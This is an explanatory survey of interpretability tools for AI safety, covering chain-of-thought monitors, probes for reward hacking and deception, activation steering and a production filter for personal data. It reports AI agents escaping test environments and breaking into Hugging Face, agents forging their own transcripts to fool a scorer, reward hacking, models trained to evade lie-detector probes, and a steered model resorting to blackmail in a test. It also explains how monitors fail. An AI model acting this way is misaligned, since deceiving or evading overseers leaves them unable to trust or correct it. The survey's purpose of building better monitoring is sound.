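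Reading the chain of thought can still be very effective. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that this supports monitoring written reasoning, which is different from reading a model's activations.

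The same incident shows how written evidence can become unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful small-scale forgeries, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

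As far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's activations during the incident, and the investigators couldn't query the model afterwards. Activations might have helped, since editing a transcript doesn't change what the model computed when it acted. But the incident involved a large model, a complex environment and long chains of thought, and Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with all three.

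The value of an internal monitor therefore depends on what it would catch that a good text monitor would miss. *Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, calls this an open question, and notes that finding interesting information in a model isn't the same as making it safer than simpler methods would.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. A coding agent might find the answer key, exploit a bug in the grader or write code that handles only the test cases. If training rewards these shortcuts, the model learns to repeat them.

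Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, tested three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for agents. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

Those figures depend heavily on what counts as hacking. Goodfire's examples are models recognising that they are being evaluated, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying memorised solutions word for word when told to solve the problem themselves. Copying breaks an instruction, but it does far less harm than breaking into a grader. Recognising an evaluation isn't cheating on its own. Reasoning about hidden tests could be preparation for cheating or an honest attempt to handle cases the visible tests don't cover. A rate of 96% therefore doesn't mean the models sabotaged 96% of their tasks, and a developer adopting such a monitor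 should check which of these behaviours it flags.

The researchers looked for an internal signal by taking the difference in means between activations on simple synthetic code examples. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage was about computer makers designing processors to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a system for converting aerial photographs into maps, which cheated by hiding information in its images for later use. Neither passage resembles the synthetic code, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a quirk of that code.

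The passages don't show that the direction is active only when a model cheats, though. The passage about speed tests, for example, only explains cheating. The direction might also activate when an agent notices a loophole and decides not to use it. To measure how often this causes false alarms, testers need runs in which the model encounters an opportunity to cheat, discusses it and then does the work properly.

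Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. Even a weak probe could catch some hacks that a monitor misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve hacking. A chain-of-thought monitor catches 80 of them, and a probe catches only 60, including 10 that the monitor missed. If the probe also flags 5% of the 900 honest runs, using both catches 10 more hacks than the monitor alone but adds up to 45 false flags. The developer might have caught just as many hacks by lowering the monitor's threshold until it produced the same number of false flags. A fair comparison therefore gives the combined system and the monitor alone the same false positive rate.

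A probe's false-positive rate is hard to measure when most runs involve hacking. If 96% of runs do, only four of every 100 are honest, and a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. The probe therefore also needs testing on tasks where hacking is uncommon.

The strongest argument for probes here is that they take little compute. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts, some of which can run to millions of tokens. Having a second language model read them all would take an enormous amount of compute.

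### Labels from a model trained to cheat

A smaller experiment shows how much the source of the labels matters. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the control version on ordinary instructions and the hacking version on examples of reward hacking. They then trained SAEs on activations from both versions, and a classifier at each monitored layer to tell which version an activation came from. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all tokens and monitored layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

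The researchers then tested the monitor on versions it hadn't seen, which they had trained on mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples. The average hacking probability generally rose with the share of hacking examples, although the rise levelled off on Qwen. They also compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags):

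F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The high F1 scores in the table mean little without the share of answers that were hacks, because a monitor that does nothing useful can also score high. If GPT-4o judges 80% of answers to be hacks and the monitor flags every answer, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.89.

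During training, every token from the hacking version was labelled as hacking, including tokens in parts of an answer where nothing was wrong. The classifiers could therefore also have learned to recognise the style or subject matter of the fine-tuning data. Testing on mixtures doesn't settle this because the mixtures include the same kind of data. A stronger control would be a version fine-tuned on honest answers to the same prompts.

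In the experiment, when the models wrote out their reasoning, Llama's hacking score was highest early on and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning would be more likely to catch hacking by Llama than by Qwen. The experiment's monitor averages over the whole response, so it can also miss a short episode of hacking, as mean-based misuse probes can with long inputs.

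Writing out the reasoning, rather than answering directly, also raised the hacking score for some versions of Llama and Falcon trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples. The control versions showed no such rise. If this holds for larger models, a developer who tests a model only with direct answers could underestimate how much it hacks when it reasons at length.

*Rogue AI agents* describes probes for monitoring an agent's actions before they happen. The probes were trained on activations from just before the agent used a tool, such as a command that changes a password. They were 75.3% accurate on GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% accurate on Gemma 3 27B at judging whether the agent needed the tool, and 90.3% and 88.5% accurate at judging how risky the action was. Simple linear probes were more accurate than probes that used SAE features. According to the post, however, the probes may partly be picking up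 evidence already in the text. For example, if the conversation mentions resetting an administrator's password, a text classifier could also predict a risky action.

### Probes for deception

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) summarizes progress on deception probes, which have reported high accuracy in controlled settings. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell judged whether statements were true with over 80% accuracy, and Bürger and colleagues later reached 94%. More recent probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones.

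Some of this work is about truth and some is about deception. A false statement isn't always deceptive, as when a model repeats a common misconception. A model can also mislead with a true statement, for example by reporting that usage of an app is up 12% when someone asks whether the app has had any safety problems. A probe trained on true and false statements could miss this kind of deception.

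*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested how well probes trained on simple statements detect more realistic deception. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using true and false statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", with prompts such as one telling the model to pretend to be honest. They then tested them on ten datasets of the model's own responses in scenarios involving different kinds of deception. None of these datasets overlapped with the training data, which avoids part of the problem in *Rift*, where the same template appeared in training and testing. The paper reports that its probes detect intent instead of patterns in the content.

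It also compared two ways of choosing a probe. One was to pick the probe with the best average on 150 validation examples from three of the datasets and use it everywhere. The other was to pick the best probe for each dataset after testing them all on it. The second method gives an upper limit on performance, since a developer monitoring real traffic doesn't know which kind of deception will come next.

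False positives add up when a developer runs several specialised probes at once. If each of ten probes wrongly flags 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, together they flag 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The developer would have to raise the thresholds, which would make each probe miss more dishonest responses, or send the flagged responses to a second stage of checking.

Good results from deception probes may not hold up as models and tasks change. In the UK AI Security Institute's research on sandbagging, the probes did well, while a black-box monitor did worse as the tasks became harder. But according to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes' performance also declined in later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Developers can't assume that a probe that works on a small open model will work on a much larger one doing weeks of engineering.

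### Learning from a handful of examples

Developers would depend less on staged examples if a probe could learn from a few real ones. A developer monitoring its own agents might have five confirmed cases of sabotage and millions of ordinary transcripts. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this situation using spam and honesty detection.

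With only 1 to 10 positive examples, training a probe on many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. This is useful because negatives are easy to collect. A likely reason is that a large sample of ordinary activations helps the probe distinguish what is unusual about the positives from normal variation. With five positives and five negatives, almost any chance difference between the groups could look important.

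Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples based on the real ones. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Adding too many made the probes worse, perhaps because the added examples shared patterns typical of the language model that wrote them. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples, which is a good sign for production models. But spam is much easier to define than sabotage, and a few known cases of sabotage may have little in common with later ones.

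A developer with no labelled examples could look for existing neurons that respond to the behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons in open models by examining the text that activates them and what they add to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These tests are weak evidence about detecting misconduct because they used harmful text, but neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A neuron chosen this way could find the first few cases, which people could then check and use to train a probe.

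### What happens when a probe's score enters training

Once a probe can detect cheating during training, the developer could penalise the model whenever the probe flags cheating. This might make the model honest, but it might also teach the model to cheat in ways the probe misses, so that the developer no longer sees it.

Something similar has happened with written reasoning. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when its chain of thought indicated a plan to hack its reward. The model changed its chain of thought to avoid triggering the monitor.

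Cundy and Gleave, who work at the research institute FAR.AI, tested what happens with a probe. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app's internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. One answer admits the problem and the other denies it. The experiment had three steps:

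1. The researchers trained a probe on the labelled answers to 5% of the questions.
2. The probe screened the deceptive answers to the remaining questions. A simulated labeller gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. The last value assumes that a labeller who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to the truth.
3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models on preferences generated from these rewards.

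If the probe catches a share p of lies and the model can't predict which ones, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than the reward for telling the truth when p is above one third, so even a mediocre probe could make honesty the better choice on average. But a model that learns which lies escape detection can earn a reward of 2 every time, so the outcome depends on whether the model finds those lies during training.

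The researchers tried two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself. Some models trained this way evaded the probe and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it has much less opportunity to discover new lies. At realistic detection rates, models trained with DPO gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time.

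GRPO also produced honest models when the probe caught a high enough share of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point:

score = reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed. The penalty discourages the model from developing an elaborate new way of lying. It helps because the starting model is already fairly honest, whereas staying close to a dishonest starting model would preserve the dishonesty.

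Detecting more lies also produces more false alarms. As the researchers lowered the probe's threshold, the share of lies caught rose from about 35% to 99.8%, but at the upper end the probe flagged 25% of truthful answers. In their setup, every flagged answer goes to a more careful and expensive labeller, so the settings that favour honesty also require more review.

The experiment leaves out one way of evading detection. The probe read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so the trained model could evade it only by producing deceptive text that the probe failed to recognise. If a probe instead monitors the model being trained, training might also change how that model represents deception until the probe no longer detects it.

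A developer can create this incentive without putting the score directly into the reward. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving labellers a probe-based alarm amounts to the same procedure. Discarding every training run that a probe flags raises the same concern, since the hacks that remain are the ones the probe missed. Goodfire's suggestion of using flags to find and repair broken tasks is safer because it removes the reward for hacking. A second detector, kept out of all training decisions, could help show whether misconduct has really declined.

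Misuse filters largely avoid this difficulty because they target people's requests. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, notes that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems described earlier don't address models that learn to evade probes through reinforcement learning.

### Monitors that developers run now

OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its internal system for detecting misconduct. According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes read activations at every token the model generates and escalate anything concerning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the later layers, in order, as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. As in the cascades against misuse, anything the probes miss may never reach these layers. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks,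 and also audits current internal traffic.

Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. These monitors could describe misconduct that nobody had thought to train a probe for, such as an agent planning to blame a failed test on a colleague. A description also gives a reviewer more to investigate than a probe's score does.

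Lindsey also says that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The invented details and missed suspicions in the Opus 4.6 audit support this caution. A monitor that used as much compute as the natural language autoencoders in that audit would also be limited to reading selected tokens, so something else would have to choose them.

The right response to a flag depends on how reliable the monitor is. If an explanation mentions hiding a failed test, a reviewer can compare the agent's report with the test log, which takes little time and doesn't require trusting the explanation. Automatically shutting down the agent could destroy days of legitimate work if that detail was invented.

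## Steering a model while it runs

Unlike a monitor, which can block an answer or send it to a reviewer, steering changes how the model answers. It doesn't change the weights, so an operator can adjust it between requests or switch it off. Testers already steer models to suppress evaluation awareness, and developers can steer during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning a trait. Steering is harder to justify for the answers users receive, because an operator can usually change those by editing the system prompt.

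### Four ways to change an activation

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1, so that h·v is the activation's score along the direction. The most common intervention adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Researchers usually steer the residual stream at one layer, often near the middle of the model, for every token of the prompt and response. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that steering only the response worked about as well in its tests.

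The projection from the anger example can be written as

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Later layers can add the direction back to the residual stream, so removing it completely requires projecting it out again at each of those layers, for every token.

An operator can also fix an SAE feature at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps. The operator runs the SAE on h, replaces the value aᵢ of one feature with c, decodes the result, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Everything except the chosen feature cancels:

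h′ = h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the dictionary. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction therefore doesn't damage the model. Jørgensen and Hansen intervened at one layer, on every token.

Activation capping, introduced in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), changes an activation only if its score falls below a floor τ:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Despite the name, this version sets a minimum, but replacing min with max makes it set a maximum. The researchers had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect, and they did so at every token.

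The table shows what each intervention does to an activation with a score of 2 and one with a score of 7. In the third row, the feature's value is assumed to equal the score.

| Intervention | Score of 2 becomes | Score of 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3v | 5 | 10 |
| Projecting v out | 0 | 0 |
| Fixing the feature at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capping with a floor of 5 | 5 | 7 |

### Strength against fluency

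Heyman and Vandeputte measured how the effect of steering trades off against coherence by steering open models towards malice, sycophancy and hallucination. They varied α until a judge model rated the answers at a chosen level of coherence out of 100, then recorded how strongly the answers showed the trait. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Method | Trait score at a coherence of 80 | Trait score at the coherence of prompted answers |
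|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Learned strength for each token, one layer | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Learned strength for each token, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | not measured | 71.6 |

Steering with the difference in means lost more than half its effect when the steered answers had to be as coherent as prompted ones, so a test that ignored coherence would have made the method look much better than it is.

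The two learned methods in the table imitate a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations with and without a prompt asking for the trait, and found that the prompt changed them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Adding the same vector everywhere doesn't reproduce that. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), instead sets the strength from the activation itself:

h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v

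Training chooses w, b and v so that the steered activations match the prompted ones.

### Changes nobody asked for

Steering can change answers in ways the operator didn't intend, even when the text stays fluent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 behaviours, such as concision and detecting harmful intent. In three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the researchers found directions that reliably changed 47 to 52 of these behaviours. They steered with each direction at five strengths, all within a range that kept the text from degenerating, and had a judge model score every answer on all 67 behaviours.

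Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. Some behaviours were much riskier to steer than others. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for harmful-intent detection changed 9. Much of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so an operator who wants more initiative can also expect longer explanations.

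The similarity between two steering directions is a poor predictor of these effects. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. This undermines the common safety check of confirming that a new direction has low similarity to the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity was no evidence that steering would leave refusals intact. They also cite studies in which steering towards harmless compliance or a particular style weakened refusals.

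One proposed method estimates how a direction's effect spreads through later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. When it flagged a side effect, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to help choose which behaviours to test first, but not to replace the tests.

### Steering only some requests

One way to limit side effects is to steer less often. Adding a refusal direction to every request, for example, makes a model refuse ordinary questions as well as harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a detector that decides when to intervene. Their method, CAST, uses one direction c for the condition and another, v, for the behaviour:

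h′ = h + g·α·v

The switch g is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. To set it, CAST measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which simplifies to

|h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

This value is larger the more closely the activation lines up with the condition direction. In practice, CAST first puts the projection through a squashing function. A search over training examples picks the layer, the threshold, and whether values above or below the threshold count as a match. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model, CAST checks at layer 7, and a value below 0.048 triggers steering. Once triggered, CAST adds v for all the tokens that follow.

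The researchers tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

Conditional steering adds nothing when g is 0, as it should be for ordinary requests, so the model answers them exactly as it would without steering. Side effects are limited to requests that trigger the detector, but the detector makes mistakes. If refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, the model would refuse an extra 8,000 to 22,000 of every million ordinary requests.

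A service that only needs to refuse can return a fixed message whenever the detector fires, without steering. Conditional steering is more useful when the model should still answer, but differently, such as more cautiously. Later methods control the steering more finely. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) learns how strongly to steer each activation, and reports less toxic text and a smaller loss of performance than CAST. *GAPS* (2026) makes a separate steering decision for each number in the activation at each step.

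### Capping along the assistant axis

Activation capping steers the model only when its activation falls below a set floor. *The Assistant Axis* uses it to keep a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. The axis is the model's average activation when it answers normally minus its average activation when it plays other characters. In simulated conversations, three open models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even without jailbreak attempts.

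The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of scores across many normal and role-playing answers. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, and it did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

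That is a good result for such a simple change, but far from complete protection. If a jailbreak worked 80% of the time without capping, a 60% reduction would leave it working 32% of the time. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these results, so capping may do somewhat worse on new prompts.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues that capping should cause fewer side effects than constant addition because it leaves most activations unchanged. How many it leaves unchanged depends on where the floor is set. In *The Assistant Axis*, the floor was close to the average score of ordinary assistant answers, so many of those answers probably scored below it and were shifted slightly.

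The push would be larger in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured Qwen 3 32B's normal state in 31 languages. Only English scored above the floor calibrated on English. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal state in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with the least text on the web. The axis also varied by language, and its cosine similarity to the English axis, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

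In tests on a persona jailbreak in nine languages, constant steering towards the assistant end of the English axis reduced the share of responses giving clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis lowered it further by only about 2 percentage points at best. An operator with limited time should therefore recalibrate the floor for each language before extracting new axes.

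Text can also restore the assistant role. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions with 23 frontier models from 10 organisations. The assistant persona drifted substantially in some sessions, and inserting a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. A reminder works without access to activations, but this result doesn't show that it would stop jailbreaks as well as capping does.

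### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early comparison of steering with prompting. The task is to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features, and two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each steered at two layers.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote answers that expressed it, and the researchers combined these with ordinary answers to make 144 training examples. They then steered the model on ten instructions at 14 strengths, using five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

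score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points on the three measures scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well just by repeating the word "bridge".

The benchmark also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. These are averages over both models and all the layers tested:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
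|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.157 | 0.917 |
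| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and fine-tuning beat every method that only adds a direction. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, a large-scale example of how a direction can correlate with a concept without having much causal effect on the output. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering either.

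Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts, but an operator who could use either method benefits from that training. A better reason for caution is that the task rewards mentioning a topic, while production uses are more likely to involve manner or safety, where success is harder to judge.

Later work improved the scores considerably. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output rather than by the text that activates them, and nearly tripled the SAE score on Gemma 2 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and came close to the original LoRA result, but still scored below prompting. At layer 20, the all-layer version of PSR scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Fine-tuning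 has also improved, with *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reporting 0.914 for a LoRA on the 2B model.

Activation steering can now beat a prompt on AxBench, but the benchmark measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test, SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on the same two models and also measures knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. In the paper's overall comparison, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without also doing more damage.

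Part of this damage is that answers become less relevant to the question, especially in other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish). The table shows changes from the unsteered 2B model on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
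| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

SteerScope's overall comparison gives eleven side effects equal weight, but the ranking of methods varies from one side effect to another. An operator who cares mainly about one, such as jailbreaks, should look at the results for that side effect separately.

### Finding features that steer

Choosing features by their effect on the output works because the text that activates a feature can be misleading about what steering it will do. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary report from Anthropic, describes two features that both respond to the colour green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the second did nothing. The second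 feature mainly connected to later features for numerical colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activate each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.446, while adding its downstream connections instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, Claude scored 0.355.

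The connections clearly add information, but a ranking this weak can only shorten the list of features to test. Choosing the wrong one can also matter for safety. Of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers strengthened it.

### People using steering tools

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use steering to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image caused a wrong classification. In the other, the model favoured lower-status job labels for women. Participants first saw only which SAE features had contributed to each prediction. They could then turn individual features down to zero or up to double their value and rerun the model.

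All eight participants corrected both errors, seven of them mainly by suppressing features. Six based their trust on how the model responded, not just on whether an explanation sounded plausible. But some fixed an error without identifying its cause, and such a fix may work for one image and fail on the next. Participants worried about this and about effects on other predictions. Everyone first used the tool without steering, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

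The study doesn't show whether steering helps people who use language models. Labarta and colleagues came closer to testing this by having 190 people rate text from a model steered towards various emotions. The raters noticed the intended emotion, but strong steering made the text less coherent.

### Where steering could still beat a prompt

A well-written prompt is the better starting point for most changes. In the published tests, steering has the clearest advantage when it is added to a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four open models on formatting instructions. With the instruction in the prompt, the models followed it 62% to 86% of the time. Adding steering at one layer raised this to between 83% and 93%, though coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100.

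An operator can also adjust the steering strength α by a set amount, such as 10%, whereas rewording an instruction like "be somewhat more formal" has less predictable results. Numerical control could suit a product with a slider for tone, provided the developer has tested the whole range for side effects.

Another possible advantage of steering is that prompts can't switch it off, because the intervention is in the serving software. A user's message, or text hidden in a document, may get a model to ignore its system prompt. Such text can still push the activations in the opposite direction from the steering, and many of the persona jailbreaks still worked despite capping.

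Steering can also save the tokens a prompt would use. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens on AxBench, or 93 million tokens over a million conversations. The real saving would be smaller, because a service can reuse the KV cache for a prompt that every conversation shares.

The best-known public use of steering was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic let people chat with for about a day in 2024. Anthropic had fixed an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, and the model brought the bridge into answers about almost anything. The demonstration showed that feature steering could work on a large commercial model with many users, but the change made the model worse at its job by design.

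Operators of open models can now steer them with published software, including an open-source toolkit that Lee and colleagues released through IBM. The experiments described here were run on open models or in Anthropic's own research tests. They show what steering can do under test conditions, but not how often companies use it in their products.

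## Turning a finding into a maintained component

A company can't yet depend on a probe or steering vector that has only worked in an experiment. Engineers have to connect it to the running model, decide what happens when it's wrong, and keep checking it as users and models change. Researchers get little credit for this work. Orgad and colleagues observe that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering", even though they also test whether a finding is real.

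### Two guides and one deployment

Orgad and colleagues offer researchers a checklist with six steps:

1. Define a specific problem to solve.
2. Identify who will act on the finding, such as developers, engineers who run a service, or regulators.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the action and measure its effect.
5. Test it in realistic conditions, on large models and real data.
6. Judge it by practical measures: whether it beats prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves other abilities intact and gives its audience usable explanations.

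Zhang and colleagues organise the work as "locate, steer, improve". Locating means finding the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, for example by probing or patching. Steering means acting on that part, which for them includes editing weights as well as changing activations. Improving means using the change to make the model safer, more capable or more efficient.

Rakuten's filter for personal data is a useful test of both guides because Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes it in detail. The filter runs a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a "sidecar" on the same messages as the model that answers users, and reads only the sidecar's activations. It converts the activations after layer 12 into 32,768 SAE features and passes these to a classifier, which labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none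 of these.

| Checklist step | Rakuten's filter |
|---|---|
| Problem | Personal data in messages to AI agents |
| Audience | The engineers who run the agents |
| Action | Remove the data before further processing |
| Measured effect | Comparison with other probes, prompted language models and a fine-tuned text model |
| Realistic conditions | Trained on synthetic text, tested on real messages in English and Japanese |
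| Practical measures | Much cheaper than prompted models, no more accurate than the fine-tuned one |

The probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers prompted the same Llama model to find personal data. It cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. But when the researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller text model, it matched the probe at marking the exact boundaries of each item of personal data and beat it at finding at least half of each item.

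That favours the fine-tuned model by the standard in the checklist's last step, and Goodfire accepts that some users should choose fine-tuning. But it argues that probes are easier to maintain. To detect a new kind of data, a company would have to retrain the fine-tuned model without damaging what it already does, or run a second one. Once a sidecar is in place, another probe needs little training, adds almost nothing to the running cost and leaves the existing probes unchanged. This argument is much stronger for a company with dozens of rules to enforce than for one with a single rule. A comparison with simpler methods should include the cost of later changes, which the checklist leaves out.

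"Locate, steer, improve" fits the filter less well, because the filter doesn't steer the model. In their table of papers, Zhang and colleagues leave the steering column blank for this kind of monitoring work. Their scheme is more helpful for changing a model, because it pairs each measure of success with a check for side effects. A developer who strengthens refusals should also count how many harmless prompts the model now refuses. After editing a fact, they should check unrelated facts and the fluency of the text. After steering a feature for mathematical reasoning, they should test general knowledge and safety.

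### From decision to retirement

The first step in building a working service is to identify the decision that the component will inform, such as whether to hide a word or refuse a request. The next is to try the simplest alternatives, such as a rule that detects email addresses and phone numbers by their format, without a model.

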